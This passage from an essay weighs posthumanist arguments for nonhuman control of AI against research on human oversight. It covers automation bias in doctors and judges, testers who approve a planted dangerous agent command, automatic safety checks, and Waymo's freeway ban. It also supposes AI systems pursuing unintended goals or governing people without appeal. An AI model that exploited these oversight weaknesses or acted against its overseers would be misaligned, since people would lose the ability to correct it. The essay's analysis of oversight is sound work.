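- it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration; or
- it is a wide descendant of such a being.

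Suppose a company sends robots to mine an asteroid. The first robots need spare parts from Earth and send back metal, so they belong to the Wide Human. Engineers then redesign them to make their own parts. A few generations later, the robots need nothing from Earth and send nothing back. These robots are posthuman, and so are any robots they build.

Under this definition, if one of those later robots came to Earth, took a job in a warehouse and relied on the owner for electricity, it would still count as posthuman because of its ancestry. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, avoids this odd result by requiring that the being now act outside the network. He also requires it to be an agent, because otherwise any discarded phone might qualify. He defines an agent minimally, as something that maintains itself by exploiting the world around it. He adds that posthumans could acquire purposes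 that humans did not set.

In 2013, Roden did not think any existing AI had left the network, because people had to build it, maintain it and supply its power. AI systems now do far more by themselves, but they still depend on chips, buildings and electricity that people provide. Even a system that pursued a goal its developers never intended, and so had a purpose of its own in some sense, would not be independent if it stopped as soon as somebody cut the power.

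Being independent of humans is also different from ruling them. The asteroid robots control nobody on Earth, where humans might remain fully in command. Conversely, an AI that governed a country but relied on its citizens for repairs would not be posthuman by Roden's definition. Biswas Mellamphy's third stance is about who governs, while Roden's thesis is about what has left the network, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

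She also differs from him in attitude. She quotes his statement that technology could bring about "a nonhuman world that we cannot yet understand", and starts from this possibility to develop an outlook that eventually abandons anthropocentrism. But a possibility is not by itself a reason to change one's values. A man who learns that his house could burn down will probably buy a smoke alarm, and he will still care about the house.

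### Why posthuman values are hard to predict

One of Roden's reasons is that most ethical theories are about beings whose lives can go better or worse for them. Liberals especially value the ability to form and revise a plan of life. Roden draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea that the human sense of self depends on having senses and limbs joined in one body. A swarm of small machines might have experiences but no sense of self, and it would be hard to say what was good for it.

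Posthumans might also think differently. Humans have beliefs that they can put into sentences, such as that Lima is in Peru. Roden imagines beings that share rich thought without language and gradually lose the ability to hold such beliefs. They and humans might be unable to take part in each other's societies. The separation could happen slowly, and some of these beings might still manage a little conversation.

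A further reason is that nobody has seen a disconnection. Roden expects that people could not predict its results from the starting conditions and would have to let the process run to find out. He compares this to the nineteenth-century work of Frege and Boole on formal logic, which later became part of the basis for programming languages. Their contemporaries had no computer industry to observe and could not have forecast its effects.

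None of this makes posthumans incomprehensible in principle. Since Roden denies that humans have a fixed essence, he also denies that there is a fixed set of things they can never understand. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

By 2018, Roden was less reassuring. He considered a "hyperplastic" agent, which could alter any detail of its own body. He assumed that mental states depend on physical states but that nobody can infer one from the other. The agent could therefore never predict what it would believe or want after an alteration, so it would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire. Humans might not recognise it as an agent. Roden treated such an agent as a limiting case and allowed that it may be impossible in a world like ours.

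People can know that a being is harming them without understanding its values. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, software agents trade too fast for conscious beings to keep up, and planets where people live are ground up for more productive uses. Roden points out that a novelist can stipulate that such a future is dreadful, whereas people who met real posthumans might be unable to judge them fairly. People may be unable to judge how well the software agents' own lives are going, but the planets' inhabitants would not need to understand those lives to know that they themselves were worse off.

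### Whether Roden recommends it

Speculative posthumanism recommends nothing by itself, and Roden repeated this in 2018. But some of his earlier arguments go further.

They begin from the dilemma he posed for transhumanists, the "posthuman impasse". It would be irresponsible to ignore the posthumans that technology might produce, but people may have no way to assess posthuman lives.

Roden (2011), in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, used "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that posthuman lives might be beyond human evaluation. The definition by network came later. He argued that people can evaluate posthuman life only by becoming posthuman or by being there when posthumans appear. He thought becoming posthuman was better, because those who do it may be able to shape the result, and that anyone who refuses is rejecting posthuman life without knowing its value.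 He concluded that speculative posthumanism implies "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration".

The 2013 version is more cautious. Roden says that people have an interest in making or becoming posthumans because they have an interest in understanding them, but he accepts that some disconnections could be very bad for humans. He considers the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on those who want to do something that might cause serious harm. In its strictest form, the principle would forbid almost any decision about technology, including a decision to give up a technology. A milder form requires some evidence of harm before it applies, but he thinks this evidence will not exist until a technology is about to produce posthumans. He concludes that trying to create them is compatible with reasonable precaution.

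Even this weaker conclusion rests on a doubtful step, from having an interest in knowing what posthumans would be like to having a reason to create them. Someone who finds an unlabelled bottle in a garage has an interest in knowing what is in it, but that is a poor reason to drink from it. Waiting also keeps more options open, because people can still decide to create posthumans later but may be unable to undo the creation of self-sustaining beings.

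Roden leans towards creating posthumans, strongly in 2011 and less strongly in 2013. But he wants to find out what their lives would be like, and in 2011 he preferred that humans find out by changing themselves. If anyone adopted the third stance as a programme, it would mean handing government over to an AI, which Roden does not recommend.

Roden later also argued that people cannot deliberate properly about becoming posthuman, because the change would alter who has a right to take part in the decision. Nobody can consult posthumans before they exist, but parents cannot consult their future children about moving abroad either, and the existing members of the family still have a say.

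### Dropping the human/nonhuman pair

In *Edge{s} of the “Anthropocene”: Standard and Non-Standard Post-Humanisms*, Biswas Mellamphy calls her three outlooks "onto-political modes", meaning ways of combining a view of what exists with a view of politics. Supporters of the third mode reject both centring and de-centring the human. They would also drop the human/nonhuman distinction, which the original third stance still relied on.

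De-centring humans may seem not to go far enough, because saying that they are not at the centre still singles them out. Roden has a similar doubt about his own theory. He suggests that the Wide Human may be another way of asserting human privilege, since it describes toothbrushes, pigs and possible future minds by their relation to "us".

Without the pair, people would have to rewrite many rules. A hospital that now requires a human to approve each operation might instead require approval from someone or something that can explain the decision and answer for it. This could be an improvement, because the new rule states the reason for wanting a human. It would also reduce Estrada's worry that institutions sorting people from machines will misclassify some people.

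However, the word "human" is useful partly because it covers people who might fail whichever test replaced it. A newborn baby can neither explain a decision nor answer for one, but the law protects her because she is human. A rule that protected anything that can feel pain would cover the baby, but perhaps not a man in a deep coma.

A year later, Biswas Mellamphy and her co-author J. Vangeest used more drastic language, arguing that a truly non-anthropocentric story about the environmental crisis would need to move "toward human abolition and disconnection". They probably mean abolishing the human as a category, which can be done without harming any people. But Roden uses "disconnection" for beings that actually leave a network. Putting the two words together makes it hard to tell whether they want to change people's ideas or the world.

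### Bratton and the human self-image

Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology, criticises human-centred thinking about AI without giving up human direction. He directs Antikythera, a research programme on the philosophy of computation. Alignment usually means getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. In his 2023 talk *After Alignment*, Bratton asks whether AI should align with human wishes and with humans' image of themselves.

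Bratton mainly criticizes what he calls Reflectionism, the belief that AI does or should resemble humans. Alan Turing offered humanlike conversation as a sufficient sign of intelligence, but Bratton thinks people later treated it as a necessary one. By that standard, a machine is intelligent only if it thinks the way humans believe they think. People who look only for that kind of likeness can miss other similarities between AI and humans. For example, Bratton says that research into how AI systems detect the edges of objects in images pointed scientists towards an unidentified mechanism in the human brain that does much the same thing.

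Bratton also finds a contradiction in public debate. Popular writers on AI ethics complain that AI reflects human prejudice, while popular writers on alignment fear that it departs from human values. He allows that both can be right if they define alignment more precisely. A single hiring program might have both faults, copying an employer's old prejudice against women and also favouring applications in a particular font, which no employer wanted.

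He proposes alignment in both directions, with AI adapting to "culture's wisdom" and culture to "AI's disclosures". Telescopes changed people's idea of where they are in the universe, and scientists know about climate change largely through computer simulations. If AI makes discoveries of this kind, people should change their beliefs, but it is less clear that they should change their values. A simulation might show that turning a valley back into bog would store the most carbon, but it could not show that the villagers ought to lose their homes.

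Bratton does not take the out-of-the-loop stance. He calls it essential that human intelligence orient AI towards "viable planetary futures", and he accepts alignment in the ordinary sense as a way of making AI work. Humans would still direct AI, but without trying to make it resemble them. Biswas Mellamphy can use his criticism of human-centred AI, but he gives her no support for nonhuman control.

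### Recommending it without human values

Anyone who recommends nonhuman control has to give a reason, and the reason will draw on human values. Suppose a campaigner wants an AI to govern because it would stop extinctions. If the AI began to wipe out species for its own purposes, she would presumably withdraw her support, because she has been judging it by a human standard.

The campaigner can reply with a distinction that *Note on Anthropocentrism* (2020), a blog post about Roden's book, borrows from the philosopher Richard Rorty. People privilege their own perspective methodologically when they start from the concepts they have and remain willing to revise them, and cosmologically when they claim that their perspective has a special place in the order of things. The campaigner cannot avoid a human standpoint, but she needs to privilege it only methodologically, so she can use it to argue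 against human rule without contradicting herself.

But her support is still conditional, and the third stance requires more. If nonhuman reasons come first, the AI's decisions stand even when they don't meet her standard. She would be endorsing its goals in advance, and if Roden is right, nobody can predict what those would be. It is hard to imagine a good reason to do that.

The blog post also suggests that posthumans might look back and make sense of both human agency and their own, seeing humans as their ancestors in a logical progression. Perhaps they would, but people deciding now cannot rely on a justification that does not exist yet. Conquerors have also described their own rule as the natural outcome of history.

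The objection does not affect Roden's basic claim, because a person can say that something might happen without recommending it. Biswas Mellamphy can give the same answer as long as she keeps to speculation.

### Nobody to appeal to

Suppose an AI that governs a city demolishes a street, and a woman who lived there wants her home back. No human can reverse the decision, and the harm to her does not give the AI a reason to reconsider. She is like someone who lost a house in a storm, except that the AI that destroyed her home also governs her.

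A posthumanist could reply that hens already live like this. Farmers rule them for human purposes, and the hens have no recourse. This is a fair point against people who find the arrangement intolerable for themselves but acceptable for hens. It is a reason to give hens better advocates, though, rather than to take advocates away from people.

Roden's go-betweens could also help by explaining the AI's reasons to the woman and her reasons to the AI. However, these explanations are of limited use if the decision-maker has no interest in her case. She needs someone who can change the decision and has a reason to do so.

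A better reply gives up human priority but keeps human standing. The AI might hear appeals from people, herons and other machines on equal terms, and the woman would win if her loss outweighed the others' gains. This would fit the futures Biswas Mellamphy mentions, in which humans exist but have no privileges. It would not fit a future in which humans are phased out. The AI would also have to give human suffering some weight, so its values could not be completely disconnected from human ones.

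People would also need assurance that the AI would keep hearing appeals, which is hard to get without human oversight. Herbrechter calls his position post-anthropocentrism rather than straightforward anti-anthropocentrism. Since he keeps a special responsibility for humans, he could at least tell the woman whom to complain to.

### Machines built from human work

The third stance may also misdescribe the AI that exists. The biologist Michael Levin has compared AI to a new form of life that had been around us undetected. Eryk Salvaggio, who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, replies that AI is a series of decisions by people at companies who want to sell a product. Developers train language models on human writing, so users who think they have met another mind are hearing versions of their own stories. Salvaggio compares AI to a nest, which belongs to the bird.

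He mainly worries about accountability. People who believe they have discovered a life form may treat it with respect when they should be asking a company why it designed the product that way.

In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest argues that AI needs a human in the loop to function properly, and that the technology often hides this person. Her examples include the digital computer, which displaced human computers such as Dorothy Vaughan at NASA but still needed programmers. Chatbot users may also forget the low-paid workers who refine the system, perhaps during the conversation. Guest thinks the important question is what a technology does to human thinking. For instance, a calculator can keep a child from learning to add, but it takes no skill away from an adult who already knows how.

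If Salvaggio and Guest are right, people will sometimes say that control is nonhuman when a human is in control. Operators in another country steered Kiwibot's delivery robots, so anyone who wonders who is controlling a delivery robot should first check whether someone is steering it from abroad.

Still, a thing's origins do not determine everything it will do. Roden's definition of the posthuman includes human origins, since a being with no connection to human activity would be an alien. Salvaggio himself accepts that AI has emergent properties. In the Antikythera talk, Bratton agrees that AI reflects the cultures that produced it but denies that it is only a reflection. A stock market crash can consist almost entirely of human decisions, yet nobody chooses it and few people understand it while it is happening.

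Guest's definition, which covers even alarm clocks, is also too broad to rule out disconnection. The asteroid robots would involve human thinking under this definition even after they had lost all connection with humans, because they do work that human miners and engineers once did.

People can also contribute to every part of a system without controlling it or having any way to stop it. Guest's table of examples lists the programmer as the human in the loop of a digital computer, but that programmer may have retired ten years ago.

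## What people in each position can control in practice

People can contribute to a system without controlling it, and this may be true even when the system needs their approval. Defenders of human command tend to assume that a person in the loop commands the machine. Critics of human command, such as Biswas Mellamphy, usually assume this too. Researchers have tested this assumption with doctors, judges, programmers and others, and have often found it to be false.

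*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for real control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons. Tracing means that someone can follow the behaviour back to a human who understood it and could have influenced it. Suppose a bank clerk approves every loan a computer recommends. If she would have approved a bad loan as readily as a good one, her reasons make no difference to what happens, even though she signs every form.

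### Approving before the machine acts

People who review a machine's recommendations often defer to them, which psychologists call automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error: people may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or they may follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a pharmacist might miss a dangerous drug combination because the software showed no warning, or change a correct dose because the software flagged it.

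Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. By oversight he means human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The documents take three approaches:

- Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data protection law does.
- Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Ten of them are about American tools that estimate risk in criminal justice and child welfare.
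- Seven documents ask for "meaningful" human input.

Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by hiring someone to approve everything. Discretion helps only if people know when to overrule the algorithm, and most of the research he reviewed suggests that they don't. None of the documents that call for meaningful input defines it. They do suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh other information, but he thinks these conditions are either very hard to meet or unlikely to improve decisions.

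His examples from policing and the courts show opposite problems. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule risk tools, but often to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges had real control, since their reasons changed the outcome, but they used it badly. Showing that a person controls a decision therefore does not show that the control improves it.

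Green concludes that oversight policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors shift the blame onto the people who operate the tools. But he also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes judges who followed a risk tool 70% of the time and whose error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of a control group. The review also mentions a subset of judges who did better than the algorithm. Human review can therefore improve decisions, but requiring it by law does not guarantee that it will.

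Several recent experiments have tested doctors by planting errors in the AI's advice. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

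That average probably understates the effect of a bad recommendation, because only half the cases contained one. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the bad recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that had them. The sample was small, but the result is troubling because these doctors had training and did not have to look at the advice.

Experience seems to help, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. To build the radiologists' trust, the suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, but they were wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

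| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares the radiologists' results with good and bad advice, but does not include their results with no advice. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans. Still, even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

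People miss errors partly because some are much harder to see than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, but that the researchers had written themselves. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted as a correct figure. Policymakers presumably want a human reviewer mainly for this last kind, since software can find swapped digits.

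Beck and colleagues also required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants made fewer corrections, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it, so an employer who wants errors caught might do well to choose sceptical reviewers.

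Recommendations can affect people's judgment even when their overall performance stays the same. In an experiment with 290 people, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a system that recommends an answer with one built around weighing hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding, and so made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. An employer who checked only the overall error rate would miss this change, which could matter a great deal to the people affected by the new errors.

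This could happen in hiring. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people chose candidates with the help of a racially biased AI and followed its preferences up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The AI made their choices biased, and adding a human to the process would have done little to correct that bias.

Some researchers have found much less deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. The four that found none all tested experts on their own kind of work. The mammogram study does not fit this pattern, because its radiologists showed the bias even though rating mammograms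 is their job.

A trial with real patients also gives some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't, and found no systematic difference, which suggests that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. But nobody planted errors, so the trial does not show whether the physicians would have caught any.

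Better design can restore some control. In a later trial, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic light that rated each recommendation. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, this group scored 7.6 points higher. But the colour of the traffic light came from the average rating of three other language models. The improvement therefore depended partly on those models, and the light might mislead physicians if all three were wrong together.

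### Supervising a running system

A supervisor who steps in only when something goes wrong makes fewer decisions than someone who approves everything, but those decisions may be harder. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, basing her argument mainly on industrial plants and aircraft rather than on an experiment of her own.

Designers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include dealing with emergencies. But operators who no longer run the process by hand lose the skill of doing so, particularly the sense of how strongly and quickly to react. If they have to take over, they may overcorrect and make it oscillate. They also lack a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes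 before their shift to get this feel, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. Managers may require operators to write down readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

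If the computer makes decisions faster and better than the operator can, the operator cannot check them as they happen. Bainbridge thought the operator could then judge only whether the decisions seemed "acceptable". If the plant uses a computer because human judgment is not good enough, the operator cannot do even that.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The operators may have been irresponsible, but they were also keeping up skills they would need in an emergency.

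Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of this experimentally. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules to a problem, and then made it fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the amount of control they had kept beforehand was a major factor in how well they understood it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information. Similarly, passengers may find they cannot drive a route on which someone else has taken them many times.

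Giving operators more to do may keep them involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examines intermediate levels of automation, which researchers had proposed for this purpose. But giving a task back to the operator also gives up some of the benefit of automating it.

Programmers now face the same problem with AI coding agents, which write code and run commands for them. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that programmers plan the work, monitor the agent, review the result, and then either instruct the agent again or fix the code by hand. Their role is much like that of the officer on the bridge, except that the agent may change the information they rely on to supervise it.

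The AI company Anthropic studied how people supervise one such agent, its own Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between an instruction and the next stop) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, or, in engineering terms, from in the loop to on the loop. This is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

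The company also examined almost a million actions by agents its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An AI model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers did with the results. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for very simple ones (87%). People therefore seem to check less often when checking takes more work, and mistakes in complex tasks may well be harder to find.

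User approval is often a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

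The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than usual. The results also supported a change Anthropic was making to its product, an automatic check that approves safe actions and blocks risky ones. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if the company's test overstates how well the check works, the people did badly at stopping risky commands, which was the only purpose of their approval.

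Adding a second person might not help much. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, about 75% would still get past both (0.864 × 0.864). Reviewers who see the same screen and are equally tired do not fail independently, so even more could get through. The value of a two-person check, such as the one on face matches in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, therefore depends on how good each person is. These figures do not apply directly to that check, since matching faces is a different task.

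Programmers' self-reports are consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 developers who used coding agents. About 57% said they watched the agent and intervened when necessary. But 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files. Even among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% reported doing this.

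Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have led them both to hear of more problems and to approve more actions. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical harm also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

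Supervision was also tiring. Half the developers said that agents reduced their workload, but also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. After handling many requests in a day, they may have had no attention left for the next one.

People seem to have more control over the direction of the work than over its individual steps. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a specific action. The developers in the survey most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task. This fits Bainbridge's view that an operator can sometimes judge whether a decision is acceptable without being able to check each step. A programmer who sees that the agent is building the wrong thing can stop it without reading every command, but she could easily miss one that deletes the customer database.

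### Driving without a driver

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In the engineering sense, humans are largely out of the loop while such a car drives, though remote staff may send it guidance in complicated situations.

Removing the human driver may have made people safer. In Waymo's own safety analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The result depends on which drivers the company treats as comparable, but anyone who wants a human at the wheel for safety reasons needs to explain the lower crash rate.

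On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Three of the cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, and one had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the construction incident and that no collision occurred.

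Waymo's figures and the ban are compatible. A car that drives into a construction site and hits nobody isn't counted as an injury crash, but road workers have good reason to object to it. The cars could be safer than human drivers on average and still make a mistake that most human drivers would avoid. The department also stressed that the incursions kept happening despite earlier corrective measures.

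California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows that people kept a good deal of control. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the ban covers Waymo's permits to carry passengers and to test driverless cars. The company then stopped using freeways elsewhere too, although California's order did not require this. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides. The cars could still use ordinary streets.

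The DMV ran a slower feedback loop around the cars' own without steering them, as the officer on the bridge does around the autopilot. It learned what the cars had done, compared this with what it considered safe, and changed what they were allowed to do. The construction incident took place on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), so the loop took six days. That is fast for a regulator, but a road worker with a car coming towards him needs the car itself to stop.

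Humans also keep priority in the purpose of the ride. The passenger chooses the destination, and the car makes the trip because somebody wants to go there. Waymo's safety measure counts harm to people, so it would not include a fox that one of its cars ran over. The car controls when it brakes and changes lanes, but for human ends and with human permission, which the state can withdraw. In Biswas Mellamphy's version of speculative posthumanism, by contrast, nonhuman reasons would come first.

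Green recommends replacing the reliance on individual reviewers of government algorithms with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. California's permits are similar in that the company needs permission and can lose it. But the freeway ban came after the cars had made mistakes, whereas Green wants the evidence beforehand.

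Under institutional oversight, people exercise control when they approve a system rather than each time it makes a decision, so they have time to think. A committee also has to decide whether to use the system at all, which someone reviewing its hundredth request of the day cannot do. But a committee can show its own form of automation bias by approving a hundred-page report without reading it.

### Real control and rightful control

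These findings affect the argument that humans should command AI systems so that somebody can answer for harm. A reviewer who has already handled fifty requests is likely to miss the dangerous one, so whoever arranged the work that way is a better candidate for blame. Companies that want reviewers to take responsibility would have to give them fewer decisions, more time and a real chance of noticing mistakes.

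These findings are consistent with the view that humans ought to be in command. Someone who believes that juries should be impartial still believes it after learning that a jury was biased, and wants a better jury. But the findings limit what anyone can sensibly require. If nobody can watch a quiet display attentively all night, a rule requiring operators to do so protects no one, and it gives the employer grounds to dismiss those who fail.

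Evidence of automation bias shows that machines shape human judgment even when humans are officially in charge, which supporters of sharing control might welcome. Benk and Miller's participants changed how much evidence they wanted, and their scores did not show the change. However, a machine can influence people without being their partner. A machine shaped the judgment of the physicians in Pakistan, and they became worse at diagnosing patients, which is not what Braidotti or Haraway would want from an alliance.

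Claude Code comes closer to being a partner when it stops to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, a little like a guide dog refusing to cross a road. However, Anthropic trained it to ask, and in August 2026 Anthropic also decided that new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would no longer ask for permission at each step by default. The agent had no more say in that decision than a dog has in its training, though users can change the setting back.

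Driverless cars give even less support to the idea that control ought to become nonhuman. If Waymo's figures are right, they are a reason to let machines drive because people are harmed less, and protecting people from harm is a human value. The figures don't settle whether people should give up driving. Some people like to drive, and a town might prefer trains. Crash statistics can inform that choice, but it also depends on what residents want from their roads.
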